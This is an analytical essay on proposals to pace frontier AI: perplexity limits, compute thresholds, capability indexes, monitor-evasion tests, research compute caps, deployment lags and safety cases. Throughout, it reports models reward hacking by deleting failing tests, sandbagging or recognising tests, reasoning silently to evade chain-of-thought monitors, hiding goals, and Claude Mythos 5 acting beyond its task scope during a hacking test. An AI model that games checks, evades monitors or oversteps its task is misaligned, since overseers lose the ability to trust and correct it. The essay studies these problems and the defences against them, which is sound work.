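Kaplan's figures allow a rough check against closed labs. From GPT-4o in May 2024 to o3 in April 2025, OpenAI's models gained 22 points on Anthropic's index, or about 24 a year, while their loss fell by only 0.002. The three Sonnet models gained 10.5 points in eight months, or about 16 a year, with no measurable change in loss. Ivanov used a different index, but that does not easily explain why these rates are so far above his 6.9. A perplexity limit would have slowed these two series very little.

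They may overstate what labs could do now, because both cover the period when labs introduced reasoning training, which each lab can do only once. Epoch found that its frontier rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. If reasoning training has already produced its easiest gains, a limit set today would slow progress more than one set in 2024 would have. But if reinforcement learning can still produce large gains, halving is too optimistic.

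### Keeping the measured loss high

According to 机器之心, Kaplan argues that a lab close to a limit could change how it trains and tests a base model so that its measured loss rises while the finished product stays just as good. Customers don't pay for low loss, and the lab's own staff don't rely on it in their work. To look worse on a capability index, by contrast, a lab would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results, and auditors would be more likely to catch the lie.

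Even a small distortion would benefit a lab. Raising the score by 0.03 would hide more than two months of progress at METR's faster slope. That increase also exceeds the width of Pachocki's window, so a lab could build a model that scores 0.68 and report 0.71.

A lab could make gains that a perplexity limit misses without intending to cheat. If two training methods lead to equally good products and one leaves the loss higher, a lab constrained by the limit has a strong incentive to choose that one. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people treat it as a target. Larsen and colleagues point out that it may be unclear whether such a choice counts as gaming. A company could have sound technical reasons to train for something other than predicting the next token, with worse perplexity as a side effect.

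People who agree that labs could distort perplexity still disagree about how it compares with other measures. In a comment on Manheim's LessWrong post, Zach Stein-Perlman said that it is surely easy to raise perplexity while barely harming the capabilities a lab cares about. Manheim accepted that a lab could sabotage its score on a particular dataset, but thought that most other plausible measures would be easier to distort. One reason to agree with him is that a finished model can detect a capability test and underperform on it while working normally for customers. Kaplan's comparison assumes that a bad result on the index means a bad product, which would not hold for such a model.

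Larsen and colleagues think competent technical auditors could probably catch the worst cases by reading the training code, inspecting the data, and briefly training the model further to bring out abilities that the lab had suppressed. If the model's perplexity dropped sharply after a little ordinary training, the original score was misleading. Auditors might still miss some distortions, and Larsen and colleagues expect to have to amend the rules as labs find loopholes.

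Labs use loss to forecast how strong their next model will be, so a lab that distorted its official loss would probably keep an accurate measurement for its researchers. Auditors could also look for that measurement, and a large gap between the two would be hard to explain.

### Whether a limit would lead to riskier training

Kaplan also worries because he expects labs to apply much heavier reinforcement learning to smaller, cheaper base models once a limit stops them from improving pretraining. Labs might even move part of what now happens in pretraining into this later stage, where a limit on base models would not apply.

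He thinks this would be more dangerous. Pretraining has one simple goal, while Anthropic's reinforcement learning uses thousands of environments, each with its own tasks and scoring. Any of these environments can be flawed. If a coding environment checks only whether a program passes its tests, a model that deletes the failing tests gets full marks, and further training strengthens the habit. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic believes flawed environments helped cause some recent incidents.

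Kaplan's numerical evidence comes from four Claude models that went into post-training as one group. Anthropic used automated audits to score each model for misaligned behavior; lower scores are better.

| Model, from weakest to strongest base | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Finished models behaved better when they were built on stronger base models. Kaplan says several generations of Claude have shown the same pattern, and suggests that a smarter base model generalizes better from training in good conduct. If so, a limit that kept base models weak would also make alignment training less effective.

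Kaplan describes the evidence as preliminary, in part because Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware of being evaluated. It may have behaved well partly because it recognized the audit. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put the model in an environment that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

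Anthropic's own audits support the same conclusion. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the company's report on Mythos 5.2, a sibling of Fable 5.2. Anthropic's judge found that awareness of a test had shaped a choice the model made in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the company offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behavior. Without such an estimate, nobody can say how much of the drop from 2.79 to 2.67 reflects better conduct outside tests.

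A more basic gap in the argument is that the four models show what happens when the base model gets stronger and post-training stays roughly the same, while Kaplan's warning is about heavier reinforcement learning on the same base. A direct test would give one base model several different amounts of reinforcement learning and audit each result. Kaplan's account of flawed environments makes it plausible that conduct would get worse with more reinforcement learning, but the four models' scores don't measure that effect.

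Pachocki fears the effects of better pretraining more, because it lets models reason without writing anything down. Kaplan accepts much of this and, according to 机器之心, cites OpenAI's findings, including some loss of legibility in GPT-6 Astra's chains of thought. He adds that Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its chain of thought on request. But he argues that the models used as monitors will also improve with pretraining. That helps when reasoning is written down but hard to follow, though even an excellent monitor can check only a model's actions if the model doesn't write its reasoning down.

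On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks and move the effort to alignment research and to protecting model weights from theft. Kaplan's objection also applies to this delay if the freed researchers and computers end up in reinforcement learning. A shared limit could include restrictions on where labs redirect their effort to try to prevent this, but Pachocki does not suggest any.

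### The value of an incomplete limit

Pachocki anticipated part of this problem. He acknowledges in his essay that chains of thought do not lower a model's perplexity, as overfeed.news notes, and Larsen and colleagues list progress outside pretraining among the four challenges he names. He also asked for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan's pairs are therefore a strong argument against a limit on perplexity alone. Pachocki did not propose such a limit, but perplexity is the only measure he develops, and a lab that adopted only that part of his idea would face every problem Kaplan describes. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track the capability of finished models, evasion of monitoring and AI's contribution to AI research.

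Larsen and colleagues support even the simple version. They think the gains it misses make it incomplete and are a reason to add further limits later. In their view, it would do harm only if labs and governments treated it as sufficient and stopped working on anything better, and the benefit of having a first real standard outweighs that risk. Ivanov similarly writes that half speed is better than no slowdown and might even be the right amount. Leaving post-training free also has a modest advantage, because labs would use some of their new ideas while the limit was in force and have fewer stored up for a sudden jump when it lifted.

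They are less optimistic about how long the slowdown would last. They find it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's base models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build still smarter systems despite the limit. Manheim thinks no limit on pretraining alone can be enough, and would prefer to stop all training until labs have agreed on rules.

These replies address missed progress better than they address Kaplan's fear of riskier training, since slower progress could still be more dangerous. Ivanov's figures give a rough idea of how much more dangerous it would have to be. Without a limit, his open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year, of which 6.9 came at fixed perplexity and the other 6.4 can count as the contribution of pretraining. Suppose that a limit removed those 6.4 points and that labs raised the 6.9 to 9 by shifting effort to post-training. They would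 lose 6.4 points a year from pretraining and gain 2.1 from post-training. Assuming that risk adds up point by point, this change would increase risk only if a point from post-training were more than about three times as dangerous as a point from pretraining. The threshold would be lower if Kaplan is right that weaker base models also learn good conduct less well, because the original 6.9 points would then become riskier too.

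## Other measurements a shared limit could use

Pachocki asked for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements" but didn't name the others. Kaplan has since suggested three, and lawmakers already use a fourth, training compute. One important difference is when a lab learns the result.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a lab performs to make a model. For pretraining, a common estimate is:

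operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × training tokens

Training a model that uses 200 billion weights per token on 50 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^25 operations. The lab knows this figure before it starts because it has to reserve the chips. The figure doesn't depend on any test text, and outsiders can check it roughly from the number of chips and the length of the run.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10^26 operations. A lab that crosses one of these thresholds takes on duties, such as publishing a safety framework, but doesn't have to stop training.

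On 4 December Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, some far fewer. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), the models under 10^26 include some that advanced the frontier. McCandlish attributes many recent gains to better algorithms, and says the Hugging Face incident fell outside regulation because of reliance on the 10^26 threshold.

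Anthropic has argued since June for lowering the threshold to 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. The disclosure is more credible because Anthropic is arguing for a rule that would cover more of its own models.

The word "most" allows exceptions. In the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), backslashN says the figure includes post-training. Vladimir Nesov replies that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10^26 operations. He considers a case in which Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods make each operation about three times as effective. A lab with those methods could match Fable 5 using 10^26 operations. Two such threefold gains would cancel nearly all of the tenfold reduction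 that Anthropic wants.

Kaplan thinks loss is a much better guide to capability than total training compute, because algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent gains. A better training method lowers the loss even with the same compute. According to 机器之心, he thinks a developer with no restrictions on its research could stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in any single run. If he is right, a cap on training runs at that level would hardly slow such a developer.

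Distillation is also a loophole in a limit on training compute. A lab could spend 3 × 10^26 operations on a large model and use its outputs to train a second model with 5 × 10^25. The second model would be under the limit unless the rule also counted the operations that went into producing its training data.

One advantage compute still has over the other measures is that large clusters of chips are hard to hide. backslashN worries that efficient training will weaken international agreements based on monitoring such clusters, since a small unmonitored cluster might be enough. Nesov answers that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need, which nobody knows yet.

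### Scores of finished models

A capability index reflects the gains from reinforcement learning that loss misses, but a developer can't measure it until the model is able to attempt the tests. If the limit had been 180 on Anthropic's index, Fable 5.2 would have been just within it at 179.4. Anthropic's internal model from September would have exceeded it at 181.8, but the company couldn't have learned this before the model could be tested. Testing checkpoints during post-training would give some earlier warning, though still later than a loss forecast.

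The scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. That range of almost seven points equals about five months of progress at the frontier's usual rate. Scores also depend on how the tester sets up the model. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4 on Anthropic's index, three points below Fable 5.2, but Anthropic tested its own models in a better setup. A shared limit would need common rules for which tools a model may use and how long it may think.

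Kaplan's argument that the index is hard to game is stronger for released models than for internal ones, because a low score for an internal model wouldn't disappoint customers. Anthropic's strongest model is currently in use only inside the company. A lab could test such a model with poor tools or too little thinking time, report a modest score, and keep using it at full strength for its own research.

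### Tests of evading a monitor

Kaplan also wants tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it. Such a test gives the model a chance to do something forbidden and records whether the monitor detects it.

The result depends on the monitor as well as the model. A lab that fails could improve its monitor and try again, which is the kind of progress Pachocki wants a limit to encourage. Perplexity doesn't measure this progress, because improving the monitor doesn't change a base model's score.

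The test has to measure whether a model is able to evade the monitor, since a model that behaves well may have chosen not to evade it or may have recognized the test. Testers can reduce this problem by telling the model to try as hard as it can, but they still have to judge whether it tried its hardest.

Rare failures are hard to rule out. If a monitor catches every attempt in 300 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that it misses fewer than one attempt in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure, and the result would apply only to attempts similar to those in the test. A lab could get a misleadingly good result by training the model on cases like those in the test, or by using a better monitor in the test than in daily work.

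### How much AI speeds up AI research

Kaplan's fourth measure, if loss is included in the count, would track how much AI accelerates AI research and how far people remain involved. It is the closest to his main concern. He writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight".

The most thorough attempt so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR mainly found that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI probably caused most of the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way.

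The size of AI's contribution depends on what else changed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses this equation, in which labor includes the work of both people and AI:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

A limit on AI's contribution to faster progress could allow or stop the same lab, depending on whose calculation the industry used. METR attributed 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, but Tadepalli thinks the share is below 50% once the likely growth in research compute is included. Compute growth matters because it reduces the growth in labor needed to explain an acceleration. If the pace of progress doubled while research compute stayed the same, effective labor would have had to grow about 3.5 times, but it would only have had to double if compute had doubled as well.

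Measuring the overall pace of AI progress is easier, but it doesn't show the cause. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. Progress on METR's Time Horizon benchmark, which measures the length of tasks that models can complete, sped up by 40% that October. Epoch AI notes that these changes roughly coincided with reasoning models and more reinforcement learning, so faster progress alone doesn't prove that AI is doing the research.

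A lab can test how well a new model does researchers' work instead of waiting months to see whether the lab's research speeds up. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* gives scores on Anthropic's version of this test: 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for an unreleased model. However, Mythos 5 scored lower than the preview version, so the ranking may reflect something other than general strength.

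Companies can also easily keep evidence about research speed private. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. A rival could hardly accept a shared limit based on figures it was not allowed to see.

### Kaplan's combined proposal

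On 30 November Mowshowitz complained on Don't Worry About the Vase that Anthropic had said it preferred capability evaluations but had not named a concrete metric. Four days later Kaplan named the capability index and proposed using it alongside loss and the other two measures.

Together, these measurements would cover more of a model's development than perplexity alone. A lab could forecast the loss before pretraining, test capability and evasion during and after post-training, and measure the model's effect on research once staff started using it. Kaplan also wants embedded evaluators to test the strongest internal models, since those models could accelerate research before the public knows they exist.

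Faisal connects the plan to Amodei's idea of a waiting period. As Faisal describes it, a lab would not use a new frontier model for AI research until a set number of days after training. This would give evaluators time to test the model before the lab used it to help build its successor.

Neither Faisal nor 机器之心 reports a cutoff for any of these measures, and the industry would also have to decide how to combine them. Suppose three tests each wrongly stop one safe model in twenty, and their errors are unrelated. A rule that stops a model for failing any of the three would wrongly stop about one safe model in seven. A rule that requires failure on all three would almost never stop a safe model, but it would allow a model that can evade its monitor if its index score was low enough. The first rule is easier to defend for a danger as serious as undetected misconduct.

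### Limiting research instead of models

Stein-Perlman thinks all of these limits restrict the wrong thing. In his comment on Manheim's post, he calls limiting the creation of overly capable models "a fundamentally bad way to do pacing". He expects labs would build up unused training methods during the wait, and that the slowdown would probably end suddenly if China stole them. He therefore wants to restrict AI research itself.

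His first choice is a compute cap. He links to a website where *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's total computing power that it uses to make AI more capable. The cap would cover experiments, data generation and training, along with the AI agents that help with them, whereas the legal thresholds count the operations behind a single model.

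Each company would log its computing jobs, classify them by purpose, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify. In Dean and Larsen's example, the share of a company's compute going to capabilities falls from 66% to 20%, while the share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. So the company could keep earning money from its computers while its research slowed.

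In a blog version of the text, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration of AI progress, by about a year. They call the estimate rough and think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use the year to set up a more durable system. By Tadepalli's equation, cutting the share from 66% to 15% while labor stayed the same would roughly halve the pace of software progress. The pace would probably fall further, because the AI agents doing some of the labor need compute too.

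Because the cap is a percentage, it would restrict research less as companies bought more chips. If a company's total compute doubled every year, 15% of it would equal the company's original research compute in a little over two years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap or combine it with a limit on total research compute.

A dishonest company could also rent undeclared computers or label capabilities research as something else. Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method isn't robust enough for an enforced slowdown, though they think additional checks could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, a company reporting 15% might be using 21%.

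Stein-Perlman's second choice is a deployment lag. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) defines this as a rule that a company's researchers may use only models that are at least a certain age, or models no more capable than those the company had trained that long ago. Going by release dates, with a five-month lag Anthropic's researchers in November would have used a model like Fable 5, which scores 169.9 on the company's index, instead of its internal model, which scores 186.3. Amodei's waiting period is a much shorter lag.

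A related rule, the deployment freeze, bars models above a chosen capability level from doing AI research. It still requires a way to measure capability. Under this rule, a lab could build a stronger model and, if the freeze applied only to internal use, sell it.

elifland and romeo consider compute caps about as good as lags or freezes, or slightly better. They would ideally combine them, using the cap for an immediate slowdown and the lag or freeze for its long-term benefits. Even a lag would need some monitoring of compute. As Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out, a company could otherwise run the forbidden model on computers that nobody was checking.

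### The case for limiting capability

Almost any slowdown leaves companies with something they could later use to speed up. Larsen and colleagues note that a company under a compute cap could later move its chips back to research, and that one under a deployment lag would already have stronger, unreleased models. They think such a reserve does net harm only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained. This is a good answer to the general objection to stored progress, but it doesn't address the risk of theft. Unused training methods fit on a laptop, so they are much easier to steal than chips.

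A capability limit offers some protection against theft, because nobody can steal a model that no lab has trained. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that slowing down American labs would leave Chinese companies with less capable models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. A limit on models alone would still restrict the models they could learn from, but it would not stop American labs from developing better algorithms that could be stolen.

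Tenobrus, who works at METR, gives another reason to prefer perplexity limits to limits based on compute alone. Much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from getting more out of each unit of compute, so Tenobrus considers perplexity "directionally much better than just compute". This argument is weaker against Stein-Perlman's cap, because the cap would slow the search for more efficient methods. But the cap would also become less effective if AI reduced the compute that experiments need, since a lab could then make more discoveries with the same 15%.

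The best argument for a capability limit is that it can tie further progress to what people can safely monitor. A compute cap delays a dangerous model but doesn't set a point at which a lab must stop. If researchers found a much better method in the first month, a lab could comply with the cap and still train a model that nobody knew how to monitor. Stein-Perlman is right that a limit on models lets research continue, which is a strong reason to add a compute cap. Larsen and colleagues take a similar view and would support Pachocki's proposal much more strongly if it also restricted the buildup of unused methods.

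The table applies each measure to three cases. In the first, a lab finds a way to train an equally good base model with a third of the compute and uses the freed compute to train a better one. In the second, reinforcement learning adds 15 points to a finished model's index score while its base model stays the same. In the third, a lab tries to hide how far it has advanced.

| Measure | More efficient training | Large gain from reinforcement learning | Lab that hides its results |
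|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | The score improves | No change | The lab can distort the score; auditors can look for the figures its researchers use |
| Training compute | No change if the lab spends the same amount | Counts the extra operations, if the rule includes post-training, but not the gain | The lab can split or mislabel runs; large clusters are harder to hide |
| Capability index | Rises once the better model is finished | Rises by 15 points | Hard to fake for a product, easier for an internal model |
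| Tests of evading monitors | Worse only if the new model evades more | Worse only if the training improves evasion | The lab can use an unusually strong monitor or make the model underperform |
| AI's effect on AI research | Rises if AI found the method or the new model speeds up research | Rises if the model takes over more research | Very easy to hide, because most of the evidence is internal |
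| Cap on research compute | Slows the search for such methods but doesn't forbid their use | Slows the research behind the gain | The lab can use undeclared computers or misclassify projects |
| Deployment lag | Delays the new model's use in research | Delays the improved model's use in research | The lab can use the new model on unmonitored computers |

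## What labs would have to achieve before passing a limit

Pachocki's only example of a milestone is a successor to the chain-of-thought monitor, a tool labs still depend on. In their November report on the subject, Pachocki and colleagues call monitorability a "core pillar" of OpenAI's safety cases. The successor would therefore have to replace a tool that already supports much of the argument for using today's models.

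### How labs use the monitors

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that tests frontier models. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Labs usually have one frontier model watch another, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). While an agent works, the monitor reads the agent's actions and the reasoning it writes to plan them. If something looks wrong, software can block the next action or pass the case to a person.

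Actions are often ambiguous on their own. Suppose a coding agent's program keeps failing a test, and the agent edits the test. The test may have been out of date, or the agent may be hiding a bug. The edit is the same in both cases, but the agent's written reasoning probably differs. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that monitoring chains of thought can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. The written record also helps people work out afterward what went wrong. *Suspicious Minds*, by the legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter (2026), argues that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability.

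In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended investing in chain-of-thought monitoring alongside other safety methods, but warned that it misses some misbehavior and might be fragile. They asked developers to consider how their training decisions would affect it.

### Why the monitors are weakening

Monitoring a model by reading its chain of thought works well if the model has to write down the reasoning that matters and has little control over what it writes. OpenAI's November report studies one proxy for each condition. "No-CoT capability" is what a model can do without written reasoning, and "CoT controllability" is how far it can control what its chain of thought contains. The report links no-CoT capability to perplexity and architecture, and finds that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability.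 Pachocki and colleagues call both proxies imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor this way as labs make them more intelligent.

AISI published its own figures on 2 December. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), without writing out any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model AISI had tested before could solve only problems that would take about 6 minutes. draganover estimates that OpenAI's unreleased internal model can do tasks of about 25 minutes without writing out steps, with a range of 15 to 50. These estimates aren't directly comparable, because the time a problem takes depends on the kind of problem and the person solving it.

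Skill at competition mathematics doesn't show that a model could plan a long piece of misconduct silently, since such a plan would probably involve many steps and a lot of new information along the way. Still, the jump from 6 minutes to 40 suggests that a milestone met with one model may not hold for the next. A lab that had checked its monitor on the earlier models would have had good reason to expect difficult reasoning to appear in writing, but much less reason to expect it one model later.

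Controllability has also changed quickly. In March 2026, OpenAI found that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought even when told that someone was monitoring them. Longer reasoning and additional post-training reduced their control further, and OpenAI thought the ability was unlikely to be a major risk at that point. By December, AISI found that recent models were better than earlier ones at omitting specified content when explicitly told to, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models omit content this way in ordinary use. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., AISI, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected in May.

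Some of the decline in monitorability may be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of post-training that rewards a model for writing chains of thought that are informative about its own output. This stage uses no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy one. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models with deliberately degraded chains of thought, and monitorability improved in all three. But a more informative chain of thought can still leave things out, and a model that can solve a problem silently still doesn't need to write the solution down.

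It is also unclear whether a repaired chain-of-thought monitor would count as a "successor". Pachocki and colleagues mention that a monitor could also examine a model's actions and its activations, the numbers a network computes internally. A monitor that read activations would fit the word "successor" better because it would not depend on what the model wrote, though labs would still have to show that people could interpret what it found.

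### Models that recognize tests

OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when someone is testing them, an ability it calls evaluation awareness (AIAIAI.FYI, *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers*, 2026). The models recognize test environments from inconsistencies, such as unrealistic data or tool responses.

A model's ability to recognize tests can badly distort a result. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of situations of a certain kind, but always behaves well when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes half the tests, evaluators will measure a misconduct rate of 5%. If its successor misbehaves just as often but recognizes 90% of the tests, they will measure 1%. The successor would seem five times safer, even though it behaves no better in real use.

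During an AISI test of hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of its task in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models have behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Until someone can separate these explanations, a good result from a newer model is weak evidence. A bad result is still informative, because noticing a test gives a model little reason to misbehave.

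Besides running fixed tests, OpenAI monitors models during training and internal use and has auditing agents search for misbehavior. Models see fewer signs of a test during real work, so their behavior there is more likely to be typical. But labs rely on monitors to observe that behavior, and they check the monitors with tests. If models get better at both reasoning silently and recognizing tests, monitoring and testing each become less able to make up for the other's weaknesses.

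### Turning a milestone into a test

A concrete milestone would need a property, a test for it, a pass mark and someone to judge the result. Pachocki specifies none of these, so the three candidates below are illustrations.

#### A monitor that catches planted misconduct

Labs could require a monitor to catch 99% of planted misconduct while wrongly flagging at most 0.1% of harmless tasks. Some of the material for such a test is in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), in which Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the datasets in OpenAI's test suite and code for its metric, g-mean². This metric multiplies the share of bad cases a monitor catches by the share of harmless cases it clears. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears no harmless cases. One that just met the two requirements would score 0.99 × 0.999, or about 0.989.

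The pass mark would have to be higher than what labs can already achieve. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), an automated summary of that report, monitors caught more than 80% of misconduct in artificial scenarios. A milestone of 80% on similar scenarios might therefore require no advance.

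Even 99% may be too low for a lab that uses AI heavily. Suppose its agents carry out a million tasks a day, ten of which involve serious misconduct. The monitor would miss one of these cases about every ten days. It would also raise about 1,000 false alarms a day, so only about one alert in a hundred would be real, and tired reviewers might dismiss it.

The more basic weakness is that testers can plant only the kinds of misconduct they have thought of. Developers who know the test will also tune the monitor to it, so the monitor's score will rise faster than its ability to catch other kinds. Keeping some kinds secret until the final test would help, but testers would still have to think of them.

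#### An audit that finds hidden goals

A milestone based on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, could require auditors to find goals that other researchers have hidden in a model. One team might prepare 20 models, ten of them with a secret goal, such as favoring a certain company's products. A separate team would examine the models without being told which ones had secret goals, and would pass if it classified at least 18 correctly and could describe the goals it had found. Luck could not plausibly explain a pass, because auditors who tossed a coin for each model would get 18 or more right only about once in 5,000 attempts.

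Even if the auditors found nine of the ten hidden goals, their true success rate on goals of that sort could be as low as about 55%. A much larger set of models would give a more precise estimate, but each model takes time to prepare and audit.

The auditors might also succeed because planted goals are easier to find than natural ones. A team that hides a goal usually does it with a short burst of extra training on one theme, which may leave a distinctive trace. A goal that developed gradually over months of reinforcement learning might be spread through the network differently. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic concludes from its own experience with deliberately adversarial training only that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to it is "somewhat unlikely" in the models covered. A model can also do serious harm without any hidden goal, for instance by pursuing its assigned task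 with no regard for anyone else.

#### A ceiling on silent reasoning

Labs could instead test whether models still write out enough of their reasoning for the old monitor to check. They might agree that chain-of-thought monitoring is adequate only while a model can't solve problems that would take a person more than ten minutes unless it writes out its reasoning. This test would be fairly easy to standardize. On AISI's measure, every model it had tested before GPT-6 Astra would have passed, and Astra would have failed.

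Passing the test would still leave several dangers. The test uses mathematics, and a model might be better at silent reasoning about something else. Some harmful decisions also need very little thought. And a model that has to write out its reasoning may still control what it writes, so labs would need a separate test for that.

This condition might also keep a limit in force permanently. draganover argues that labs probably can't stop the growth of silent reasoning without stopping improvements in perplexity, and that even this wouldn't be enough, because changes of architecture can also increase silent reasoning. Astra is already over the ceiling, so labs could meet the condition only by building models that were worse at silent reasoning than one they already sell. The ceiling would make more sense as a warning that labs need a new kind of monitor than as the milestone itself.

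#### Testing a model that does not exist

Researchers can test a monitor or an audit only on existing models, but meeting any milestone allows a lab to train a better model. A monitor that catches 99% of misconduct by a model at 0.71 may catch much less by a model at 0.66. The jump in silent reasoning at GPT-6 Astra shows that a relevant property can change greatly from one model to the next.

Labs could reduce this risk by making permission provisional. A lab that had met the milestone could train its next model in stages, repeat the test on a checkpoint every time the score fell by 0.01, and stop if the monitor's results got worse. Base models only predict text, so the lab would have to briefly post-train each checkpoint before testing it as an agent. This would be expensive, and the checkpoints would only approximate the finished model, but the results would be much more relevant than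 those from last year's model.

### Shared norms for testing

Pachocki also asks developers to agree on how to evaluate models at this level. The agreement would most obviously cover which tests to run, how many times, and with what tools. It should probably also require labs to report how often a model seemed to recognize that it was being tested, since a misconduct rate is hard to interpret without that figure.

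The tests need safety rules too. After the incident with Mythos 5, AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes the changes AISI made before resuming most of its testing in the autumn. It tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designs them. A similar shared norm would suit labs, because agents have caused real harm during the labs' own tests.

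Labs have already accepted something like a common evaluation. METR's pilot study covered four competing companies from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Participation was voluntary, and the study assessed risks from agents the companies were already using. Pachocki wants norms that apply before a much stronger model goes into use, which is harder to ask of a company waiting to use it.

### What a safety case looks like

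A safety case starts with a claim, breaks it down into smaller claims that together would make it true, and gives evidence for each. In this invented example, the main claim is that a lab can use model X for its own research without X causing serious harm unnoticed. The lab argues that X could do this only if it attempted the harm, was capable of it, and escaped the monitor.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | A critic's question |
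|---|---|---|
| X rarely attempts serious misconduct | No cases in 10,000 audited tasks | Did X recognize the audit? |
| X is not capable of serious damage | X failed all 50 attack exercises | Did X try its hardest? |
| The monitor would catch an attempt | It caught 198 of 200 planted cases | Would a real attempt resemble the planted ones? |

Suppose each smaller claim has a 10% chance of being false. If the claims were independent, the chance that all three were false would be one in a thousand. But the first two could fail together, because a model that recognized tests might behave well in the audit and hold back in the exercises. If those two always failed together, the chance that all three were false would rise to one in a hundred. A red team should therefore attack each part of the argument separately and also look for a single flaw that would undermine several parts.

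Real cases are much longer. Anthropic makes eight main claims about misalignment in its August risk report, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that known misalignment is unlikely to do much harm, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in several situations. It also lists ways the argument could be wrong. Evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes, and relevant abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. Both weaknesses would matter more for a model beyond a shared limit than for the models in the report.

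### How METR criticized Anthropic's argument

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that argument for METR in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. METR changed some wording after feedback from the company but none of its conclusions.

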